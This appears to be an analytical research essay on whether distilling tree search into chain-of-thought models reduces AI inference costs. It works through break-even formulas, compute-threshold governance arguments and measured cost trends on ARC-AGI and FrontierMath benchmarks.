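*nt* + *T* < *N*(*t* − *c*)

When Zhang and colleagues tested Chain of Preference Optimization, LLaMA2-7B took 1,749.1 seconds per question with tree search and 37.9 with the distilled chain. At that speed, searching 200 training questions takes about 97 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), and the distilled model saves enough time to make up for the search after 205 questions. If fine-tuning took another ten GPU-hours, for instance, it would need 21 more questions.

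The threshold hardly depends on how slow the tree is. Without *T*, it is *n* × *t*/(*t* − *c*), which stays close to *n* whenever the tree takes much longer than the chain. Mistral-7B's tree took more than twice as long as LLaMA2-7B's, but its threshold is still 203 questions, because a slower search increases both the time spent searching for training data and the time saved on each later question. To reach the threshold, a developer needs roughly as many future questions as it searched in training.

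Those questions also have to be of the same kind. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the seven datasets, so each model would have to reach its own threshold. The developer also needs more than a handful of searches before training helps. On Bamboogle, LLaMA2-7B scored lower than it had before training when it was trained on fewer than 80 questions, and it passed its starting score only at about 120.

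The calculation assumes that users would otherwise have run the tree. Most would have used a plain chain, which was already as fast as the distilled one. For them, the 97 GPU-hours add about five points of accuracy but save no time. Spread over 10,000 questions, those hours add 35 seconds per question, which nearly doubles the GPU time of a chain. Over a million questions, they add a third of a second each.

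Charlie Snell found a similar pattern without changing the model's weights. In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), he had models work on a document or the set-up of a problem before seeing any questions, and save their conclusions for later. This reduced the total cost for a given accuracy only when enough questions shared the same material. It helped most when the questions were easy to predict from that material.

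### Four rounds of deeper problems

In the LessWrong proposal, the developer repeats the cycle on harder problems. Suppose each round adds five steps to the solution and every step has three options. A round-four problem then has 20 steps, and the model has already trained on the first 15.

Let *g* be the number of options that the search still has to try, on average, at each of the old steps. If the model has fully absorbed them, *g* is 1. If it has learned nothing, *g* is 3. The number of complete solutions to search in round *r* is:

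*g*^(5(*r* − 1)) × 3⁵

The last factor is 243, the cost of the five new steps. For round four, the three cases work out as follows:

- Everything absorbed: 1¹⁵ × 243 = 243.
- Partly absorbed, with 1.5 options left at each old step: 1.5¹⁵ × 243 = 438 × 243, or about 106,000.
- Nothing absorbed: 3¹⁵ × 243 = 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

The table adds the earlier rounds and a case in which the model has absorbed almost everything. It counts only the nodes at the last level of each tree. Counting every node would raise the figures by about half.

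| Options left at each old step | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | All four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 243 | 243 | 243 | 972 |
| 1.1 | 243 | 391 | 630 | 1,015 | 2,280 |
| 1.5 | 243 | 1,845 | 14,013 | 106,408 | 122,509 |
| 3 | 243 | 59,049 | 14.3 million | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion |

The cost grows exponentially if more than 1 option is left at each old step, but the exact number matters a great deal. By round ten, when problems have 50 steps, a search with 1.1 options left at each old step covers about 18,000 solutions per problem. With 1.5 options left, it covers about 20 billion.

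If the search rewrites the old steps until they are all right, *g* is one divided by the chance of getting an old step right. A value of 1.5 therefore means the model gets 67% of old steps right, and 1.1 means 91%. At 67% per step, costs would still rise more than sevenfold with each round, even though partial absorption would look like a success on five-step problems, where it cuts the search from 243 solutions to about eight.

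Even with full absorption, the chain grows from 5 steps in round one to 20 in round four. The compute needed to generate it therefore grows at least in proportion to depth, and somewhat faster once attention accounts for much of the compute. A model that has learned to write its search into the chain doesn't count as having absorbed the old steps, because it still generates the search nodes.

### How much a good checker changes

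The bottom row of the table assumes that nothing reveals a dead end before the last step. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) makes the opposite assumption and gets very different costs. It treats a task as *m* skills that a model has to apply in order. At each step, the model finds and applies the right skill with probability *r*. A failed attempt only uses tokens, because the model keeps its earlier progress.

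A chain then takes *m*/*r* steps on average. A tree tries *b* options at each step, and a perfect checker picks out one that worked, so the tree takes:

*bm* / (1 − (1 − *r*)ᵇ)

With 20 skills, three branches and a one-in-three chance of success per step (*r* = 1/3), the chain takes 60 steps and the tree about 85. Both grow in proportion to the number of skills. Perfect distillation would raise *r* to 1 and cut the chain from 60 steps to 20. The problem above that needed 3.5 billion nodes had the same depth and number of options.

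Distillation saves far less compute where a reliable step checker exists, because search doesn't take much compute there. It could save the most where checking is poor, but searches there also produce the worst training data.

The tree uses more tokens than the chain in this model, but it can still be the better choice. Each branch has a shorter text behind it, so attention takes less compute, and for long outputs a tree with *b* branches can write about √*b* times as many tokens with the same compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues prove that the chain is best when *r* is close to 1. When *r* is close to zero, the tree's chance of success is higher by a factor of about *b*^(*m*/2), which is roughly 1,000 for four branches and ten skills, though both chances may be tiny. Branching has a larger advantage if failures do lasting damage. In an extreme example from the paper, a chain that fails at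 its first step never recovers. With the numbers above, the chain succeeds at that step a third of the time, while at least one of three branches succeeds 70% of the time.

### Who pays, and when

To turn nodes into a bill, suppose that the developer searches 10,000 training problems in each round and that a node takes 100 tokens. After round four, it trains the model on what it found, and a user brings a new 20-step problem. The user's search then covers *g*²⁰ solutions:

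| Options left at each old step | Developer's search tokens in round 4 | User's tokens for one 20-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 million | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 106 billion | at least 330,000 |
| 3 | 3.5 quadrillion | at least 350 billion |

In the first row, the developer pays a modest bill once per round, and users pay only for a single chain. In the second, the developer's bill is 438 times what it was in round one, and users pay for at least 166 times as many tokens as a single chain on each hard question. No one could afford the training in the third row, because its searches would generate more than 200 times as much text as the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models. A developer in that position would stop after a round or two, and users would pay for a full search on every hard question they could afford to ask.

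Whether another round of training is worthwhile depends on how many questions users ask at that level of difficulty. In the partly absorbed case, training on round four cuts a user's search from 106,408 solutions to 3,325, so the savings make up for the compute used in 10,000 training searches after about 10,300 questions. This threshold is again close to the number of training problems. But each new level of difficulty takes more compute, and fewer people ask questions that hard. If the model absorbs nothing, training saves no compute, however many questions users ask.

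Searching also adds to the cost of training the original model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use a standard estimate of total compute, leaving out attention:

*C* = 6*PD* + 2*PG*

A training token takes three times as much compute as a generated one, so use overtakes training once the model has generated, across all its users, more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that takes 22.5 billion answers of 2,000 tokens each, or about 136 million searches of 330,000 tokens each. In simulations, the more tasks a model has to serve, the larger the share of compute that should go into training.

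### Inference in deployment or in training

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes inference-at-deployment, the compute used to serve users, from inference-during-training, the compute used to help produce a better model. He argues that the two would have very different consequences. Most of the growth in search can happen in training if distillation works, but it has to happen in deployment if distillation fails.

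If deployment takes most of the compute and each answer needs 100 times as much, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first AI system able to do a given job as well as a person might cost more than the person's wages. That would slow its effect on the economy and give governments and safety researchers time to study it. Richer users would also get better answers. Ord notes that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference.

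Copies of a model would also be worth less, because someone who steals its weights, or downloads them legally, would still have to pay for every search. But this protects only against large-scale use. A person who wants a few dangerous answers, about biological weapons for example, could afford to run a long search on a weaker model.

Regulators would have a harder job, because several laws identify risky models by their training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, and a recent Californian law sets one of 10²⁶. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷, but stays below both thresholds. He suggests that, in addition to using the thresholds, regulators test what a model can do with a large inference budget.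 He also notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to consider inference compute.

If the compute goes into training instead, the thresholds work better, since searches that produce training data count as training compute. But the AI Act's oversight begins only when a company puts a model on the EU market, so the company could complete several rounds of search and distillation before anyone outside knew. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their internal models can do and how they plan to improve them soon. His concern fits Gwern's guess that the strongest models will mostly be used to train their successors.

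Ord is unsure whether the cycle will work for language models. It might level off quickly, need a larger model at each step or take too long per round, and the lack of any visible success so far adds to his doubt. He estimates that AlphaGo Zero ran about 1,160 rounds in 40 days, at 25,000 games per round. DeepMind could run that many because each move took the same 1,600 simulations throughout, but *rStar-Math* already needed larger searches for its hardest problems in the fourth round.

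### How much inference can training replace?

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated exchange rates between the two kinds of compute in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). For each technique, they worked out how far a developer can reduce one kind by increasing the other while performance stays the same. The table converts their orders of magnitude into multiples:

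| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Tree search in the board game Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

For most tasks, they expect that a developer can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. They think that combining techniques could reduce either kind of compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most. That might be enough for the partly absorbed case at 20 steps, but not for much beyond it. In the last row, 1,000 times more training replaces a million times more sampling. That trade would strongly favor a developer who wants to get rid of search, but a developer of frontier models can't increase a training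 run a thousandfold. The estimate also comes only from programming and formal mathematics, where failed attempts have little consequence.

Most of these rates describe ordinary training. Distillation might do better because it trains on what the search found. The Hex networks did learn through a cycle of search and distillation, but when Villalobos and Atkinson extended Jones's experiment, they found that the trade-off disappears near perfect play. Beyond a certain strength, making the network larger was not enough, and only more search improved its play.

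Snell compared spending compute on inference with spending it on training. He gave a small version of Google's PaLM 2 extra inference and compared it with a model with about 14 times as many parameters, at equal total compute. Extra inference generally worked better on easy questions, or when the model would generate few tokens in use relative to its training data. The larger model was better on hard questions or with heavy use. The break-even formula explains why heavy use favours training. The result for hard questions is less encouraging for search, which is meant to solve such problems.

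In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) uses benchmark results to test Ord's worry about thresholds. He wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs. To score 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs used 1.6 million tokens and models trained with about 10²⁵ used 111,300. He reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders. Each token from a larger model also usually takes more compute, so the difference in inference compute is probably smaller.

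At his rate of 1.4, raising a 10²⁴ model to the level of a 10²⁷ one would take about 16,000 times more inference, not far from Ord's 10,000. But Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off well before such multiples for models from every half-year he examined, and that models with more training compute did better at any inference budget. The benefit of inference also varied by model. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model gained about five times as much per additional token as its 20-billion-parameter version. He concludes that inference weakens training thresholds but does not make them useless. He has only indirect evidence on whether companies already run repeated distillation. Models are getting smaller for their training compute and cheaper to run, which would make the cycle more affordable.

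### Does the burden last?

In a separate post, Ord argued that reinforcement learning mostly helps models make good use of longer outputs, so harder tasks cost more each time someone runs them. He also read from OpenAI's charts for o1 that a hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

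Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks need longer outputs but disputes how long the cost stays high. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, partly because developers distil large models into smaller ones. In its example, which uses the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. The reply also calls the figure of 10,000 fragile, because it rests on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis, and because training methods have probably improved since o1.

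In the four-round model, if the language model absorbs nothing from distillation, each further five steps multiply the cost of a search by 243. At this rate, prices would take 2.4 to 3.4 years to fall that far, so they would barely help. If distillation half works, leaving 1.5 options at each old step, the cost rises 7.6-fold. Falling prices would offset that in about 11 to 15 months, so they could pay for roughly one more round a year. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it counts some of the progress twice, since distillation is one reason why prices fall.

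The decline could also slow. Epoch AI expects that models below some size will lack strong general abilities however they are trained, and warns that heavily distilled models seem brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Snell and his co-workers saw the same problem when they trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations to be as good as the original or better, but the models' factual knowledge got worse as the researchers added more imitation data.

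## What do measured costs show so far?

Developers publish token prices but very little about how they trained their models. Measured costs can therefore show how quickly hard problems have become cheaper to solve, but give only limited evidence of why. The best public record comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, scores models on unpublished puzzles and estimates what each run cost.

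### From $4,560 to 52 cents

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, on its ARC-AGI puzzles. With 6 samples per puzzle, the model solved 75.7% of them at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it solved 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5.

Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings, calculated by dividing the reported tokens by the number of puzzles and samples. The expensive setting generated about 170 times as many samples, which raised accuracy by 12 points and increased the cost 175-fold. This is repeated sampling, the crudest kind of search. ARC Prize speculated that o3 also searched with the help of an evaluator, but OpenAI hadn't explained how the system worked.

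The $4,560 per puzzle is an estimate. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a model it considered comparable, and it has since changed which model it uses. It first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle for the expensive setting. In spring 2025 it switched to o1-pro's prices, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the new figure could be $30,000. The current estimate uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The token count was 57 million per puzzle throughout, so the choice of price alone can make a claim about falling costs wrong by a factor of ten.

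The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was cheaper to run than the o3-preview demonstrated four months earlier, but much weaker. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it solved 41% of the puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model with less compute available per answer. It also hadn't trained directly on the ARC puzzles, whereas o3-preview had trained on 75% of the public training set. At its release, OpenAI wasn't selling a model that could match the results of o3-preview's costly sampling with a single chain.

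Google's models reached that point within about a year. The table's November 2025 figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post whose cost for Gemini 3 Deep Think is an assumption. The last row comes from AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

| System | Date | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
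| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

At an accuracy of about 75%, the cost fell roughly 53-fold in eleven months. At 87.5%, it fell about 100-fold, if the presumed price is right. The first and last rows differ in cost by a factor of almost 9,000, but the first is a very expensive search and the last is an ordinary run of a better model. The test has little room left to measure progress, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% for Anthropic's model in July 2026, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders.

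### How much of this is distillation?

This table is what we would see if a developer had distilled the search behind o3-preview's score. An expensive search solves the puzzles, and a later model solves them in one cheap chain. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think, Google's mode for exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel, used 138,000. Gemini 3 Pro apparently found the rule almost immediately.

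A model might also find the rule immediately because its training data included similar puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues tested Deep Think, they gave it the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but its reasoning still referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", as in the ARC puzzles' colour code. They take this as strong evidence that ARC data are well represented in the model, though they can't tell whether Google intended this or how much it helped. o3-preview had also trained on ARC puzzles, so familiarity doesn't explain the whole fall, though there was probably more ARC material to train on by 2026.

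At least one group has openly distilled search on these puzzles. Its system, SOAR, evolves small programs to solve them and fine-tunes a language model on its own search traces. Chollet and colleagues, who gave SOAR second prize in their 2025 paper competition, credit it with improving open-source results on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%, so distilling search can work on these puzzles. Google and OpenAI haven't published enough to show whether they did anything similar.

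Cheaper hardware and better base models must account for some of the fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes using other benchmarks. They looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, because competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. For a given score on science or mathematics questions, the cost of using these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the fall in hardware costs left a factor of about 3 a year, which they call algorithmic progress.

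That category includes better training data, more efficient network designs and every kind of distillation. For a typical open model, distillation therefore contributed at most roughly a threefold saving a year, and distilling searches can account for only part of that. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on the science questions. Gundlach and colleagues also seem to have treated a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar as a 30% cut in cost, which makes the hardware factor 1.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses 1.3, which would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5.

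The October paper also notes that this factor is close to the yearly improvement in pretraining efficiency. If distilled search had added a large saving on top of better pretraining, we might expect inference to have improved noticeably faster. The interval is so wide that this is only weak evidence against such a saving, but better base models could explain the general trend without distilled search.

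General price declines can't easily explain the fall in cost on ARC-AGI-1. Gundlach and colleagues found that, with closed models included, the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or 4- to 8-fold over eleven months. The cost on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 53-fold in that time, which is 6 to 12 times more than the trend predicts. Distillation, familiarity with the puzzles and differences between OpenAI's and Google's pricing could all have contributed, but the public figures don't show how much each did.

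Some savings require no training. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, has models play unfamiliar games through a harness, a program that passes the game to the model and manages the model's memory. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol roughly tripled its score and wrote fewer tokens when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed old material instead of losing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for a stronger model. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with a standard harness, and 99.9% for $19,000 with one that preserved its reasoning. The weights were the same in both runs, so distillation explains none of the difference.

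### Cheaper answers, more expensive frontiers

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of a whole benchmark run, multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used. This matters for reasoning models, which can charge less per token and still cost more per answer. For the models that offered the best accuracy for their price between April 2024 and November 2025, they estimate:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | 90% interval |
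|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A factor below 1 would mean a rise, so the software data are too sparse to establish that prices fell at all.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one. The rise also makes models more expensive to test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a limit of $10,000 per run, and both of Astra's runs exceeded it.

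Buyers who accept a slightly lower score can avoid much of the increase in cost. *Gemini Takes the Lead* lists the cost of running all the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite score. GPT-5.2 scored 51 and cost $2,304 to run, while GLM-5, an open model from China, scored 50 and cost $547.

Prices also fell fastest for the highest scores. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of reaching the top range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible reason, along with network designs that use only part of the model for each token. Distillation would plausibly have its largest effect on new and expensive abilities, because developers gain most from making those cheaper. But developers have also had the least time to make the newest abilities efficient by any method, so prices could fall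 fastest there even without distillation.

They then asked how quickly scores would have improved at a constant price. Among the best-value models on GPQA-Diamond, progress was only about half as fast with price held constant, so much of the apparent improvement came with higher spending per question. The difference was smaller on mathematics and software tests. They suspect that reinforcement learning helped more on those tests, since it doesn't directly make each answer more expensive.

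*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports much slower price falls. Zhu built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and a single capability score for each model, much as statistical agencies adjust computer prices for speed. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The two results differ partly because Zhu covers the whole market, whereas Gundlach and colleagues follow the best-value models. A developer choosing a model for one well-defined task can expect a rate closer to the faster one.

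Zhu's price index fell in steps as new models came out, while existing models barely got cheaper. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025. The models that entered in the months with the largest changes include DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, and the "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Most of these are small versions of larger models, which companies often make by distillation. Distillation may therefore have contributed to the decline, but this doesn't show that the larger models were searching when they produced the training data. The index stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026.

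A distilled chain should save tokens, so the price per completed task is a better test than the price per token. Zhu can neither establish nor rule out a quality-adjusted decline in the price per task, because his data are thin. His token counts come from one measurement in July or August 2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but Zhu says he can't test that estimate with his series.

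### Does waiting solve the problem?

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long the cost of inference will remain a burden. As part of his case that it will last, Ord examined the cost of running models on the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Epoch AI replies that every model in that analysis was among the best when it came out. The data can therefore show that the frontier keeps getting more expensive, but not how the price of a given task changes afterwards.

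Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. All of the saving came from using fewer tokens. Because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

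This is closer to what distillation is supposed to achieve than a falling token price is, and it is consistent with newer models' shorter chains on other tests. But GPT-5.2 may also be a larger model that does more computation per token. Epoch AI notes that models have quickly become more capable without writing out any reasoning, apparently for reasons other than reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI and Ord disagree mostly about which buyer to consider, since Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks need longer outputs. A company that always wants the hardest task a model can manage will keep paying frontier prices, as Ord expects, while a company with a fixed task can wait a year or two for the price to fall. In the three-case cost model, partial absorption would produce both patterns, with costs rising at the frontier and falling for tasks no longer at the frontier. However, better base models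 and hardware could produce the same patterns without any distillation of search.

### Search is still for sale

If training had made search unnecessary, nobody would pay extra for it. Companies still offer modes that use far more compute per answer, and outside programs still improve on the models they call:

| Change | Test | Score | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, from 6 to 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% → 87.5% | 175-fold |
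| Gemini 3 Pro to Deep Think | ARC-AGI-1 | 75% → 87.5% | about 90-fold, presumed |
| Gemini 3 Pro to the same model in Poetiq's program | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% → 54% | 38-fold |

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other companies' models, runs what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, the program collects feedback on it, and the model revises it. The puzzles suit this method because the program can test a proposed rule on the example grids before accepting it. The loop raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

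The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq later claimed 75% with GPT-5.2 and no special training of the model, although a critic objected that the method might not transfer to real problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached 77.1% by itself for $0.96 per puzzle. It scored far higher than Poetiq's search had with Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor months earlier, and cost about a thirtieth as much.

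Board games showed the same pattern. As in Go, giving the newer model more compute put it ahead again. AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Achieves 83.3% Score on ARC-AGI-2 Reasoning Benchmark* reports scores of 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and 83.3% for its more expensive Pro version. The premium buys less improvement as the ordinary model nears the maximum score, and buyers then need a harder test to judge what the Pro version is worth.

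Chollet and colleagues expect developers to build general refinement loops into their own services. Users would then no longer see a separate search program, but someone would still have to pay for the tokens the search uses. A customer who pays a single price for an answer can't tell from that price how many lines of reasoning the company ran to produce it.

Most of the cost of solving research problems comes from failed searches. In September 2026, Epoch AI ran models on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models solved two problems for up to $300 each. They reportedly solved five across attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total. If that figure includes all the failures, each solution cost more than $44,000 on average, about 150 times the $300.

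### What became of the 2024 forecasts

The commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* predicted that search would work where answers are easy to verify and training data are easy to get, and this part of the forecast has held up well. A year later, Chollet and colleagues gave nearly the same conditions for tasks that companies can now reliably automate: the training data must cover the subject, and the task must provide feedback that a program can check.

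The commenter gave only even odds of superhuman results on mathematics and programming benchmarks by 2028. Progress has been faster. Chollet and colleagues cite a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at the 2025 ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports 99% for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 AIME. But this progress may have taken more than a "moderate amount of drudgery". Anthropic alone spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

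Costs for fixed tasks fell surprisingly fast, as predicted. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post written soon after o3-preview's results, put the rate at about tenfold a year, the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues later measured. The post also predicted that frontier models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed, but that premium applied mainly to the most expensive settings. Most customers use ordinary modes, which were soon both cheaper and better than o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1.

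In a comment under that post, Gwern suggested that a developer could keep distilling its searches, cutting the cost of deploying a better model from 100 times that of models at the time to 10 times, then to the same cost, and finally to less. ARC-AGI-1 costs have roughly followed that course, but on the hardest tasks each new record has cost more than the last.

Company spending is compatible with his guess that most searching happens in private. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5, spent $183 million on research and development and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025. But research and development compute also covers pretraining, failed experiments and testing, and the accounts don't separate out searches that produced training data.

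Developers do not publish how much of their training uses search. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI described methods that don't use tree search in early 2025, but their papers don't show what other companies do or what either company has done since. A company could largely settle the question for one model by publishing how many tokens it generated in searches for training data and how many samples the next model needed to solve the same problems and slightly harder ones.
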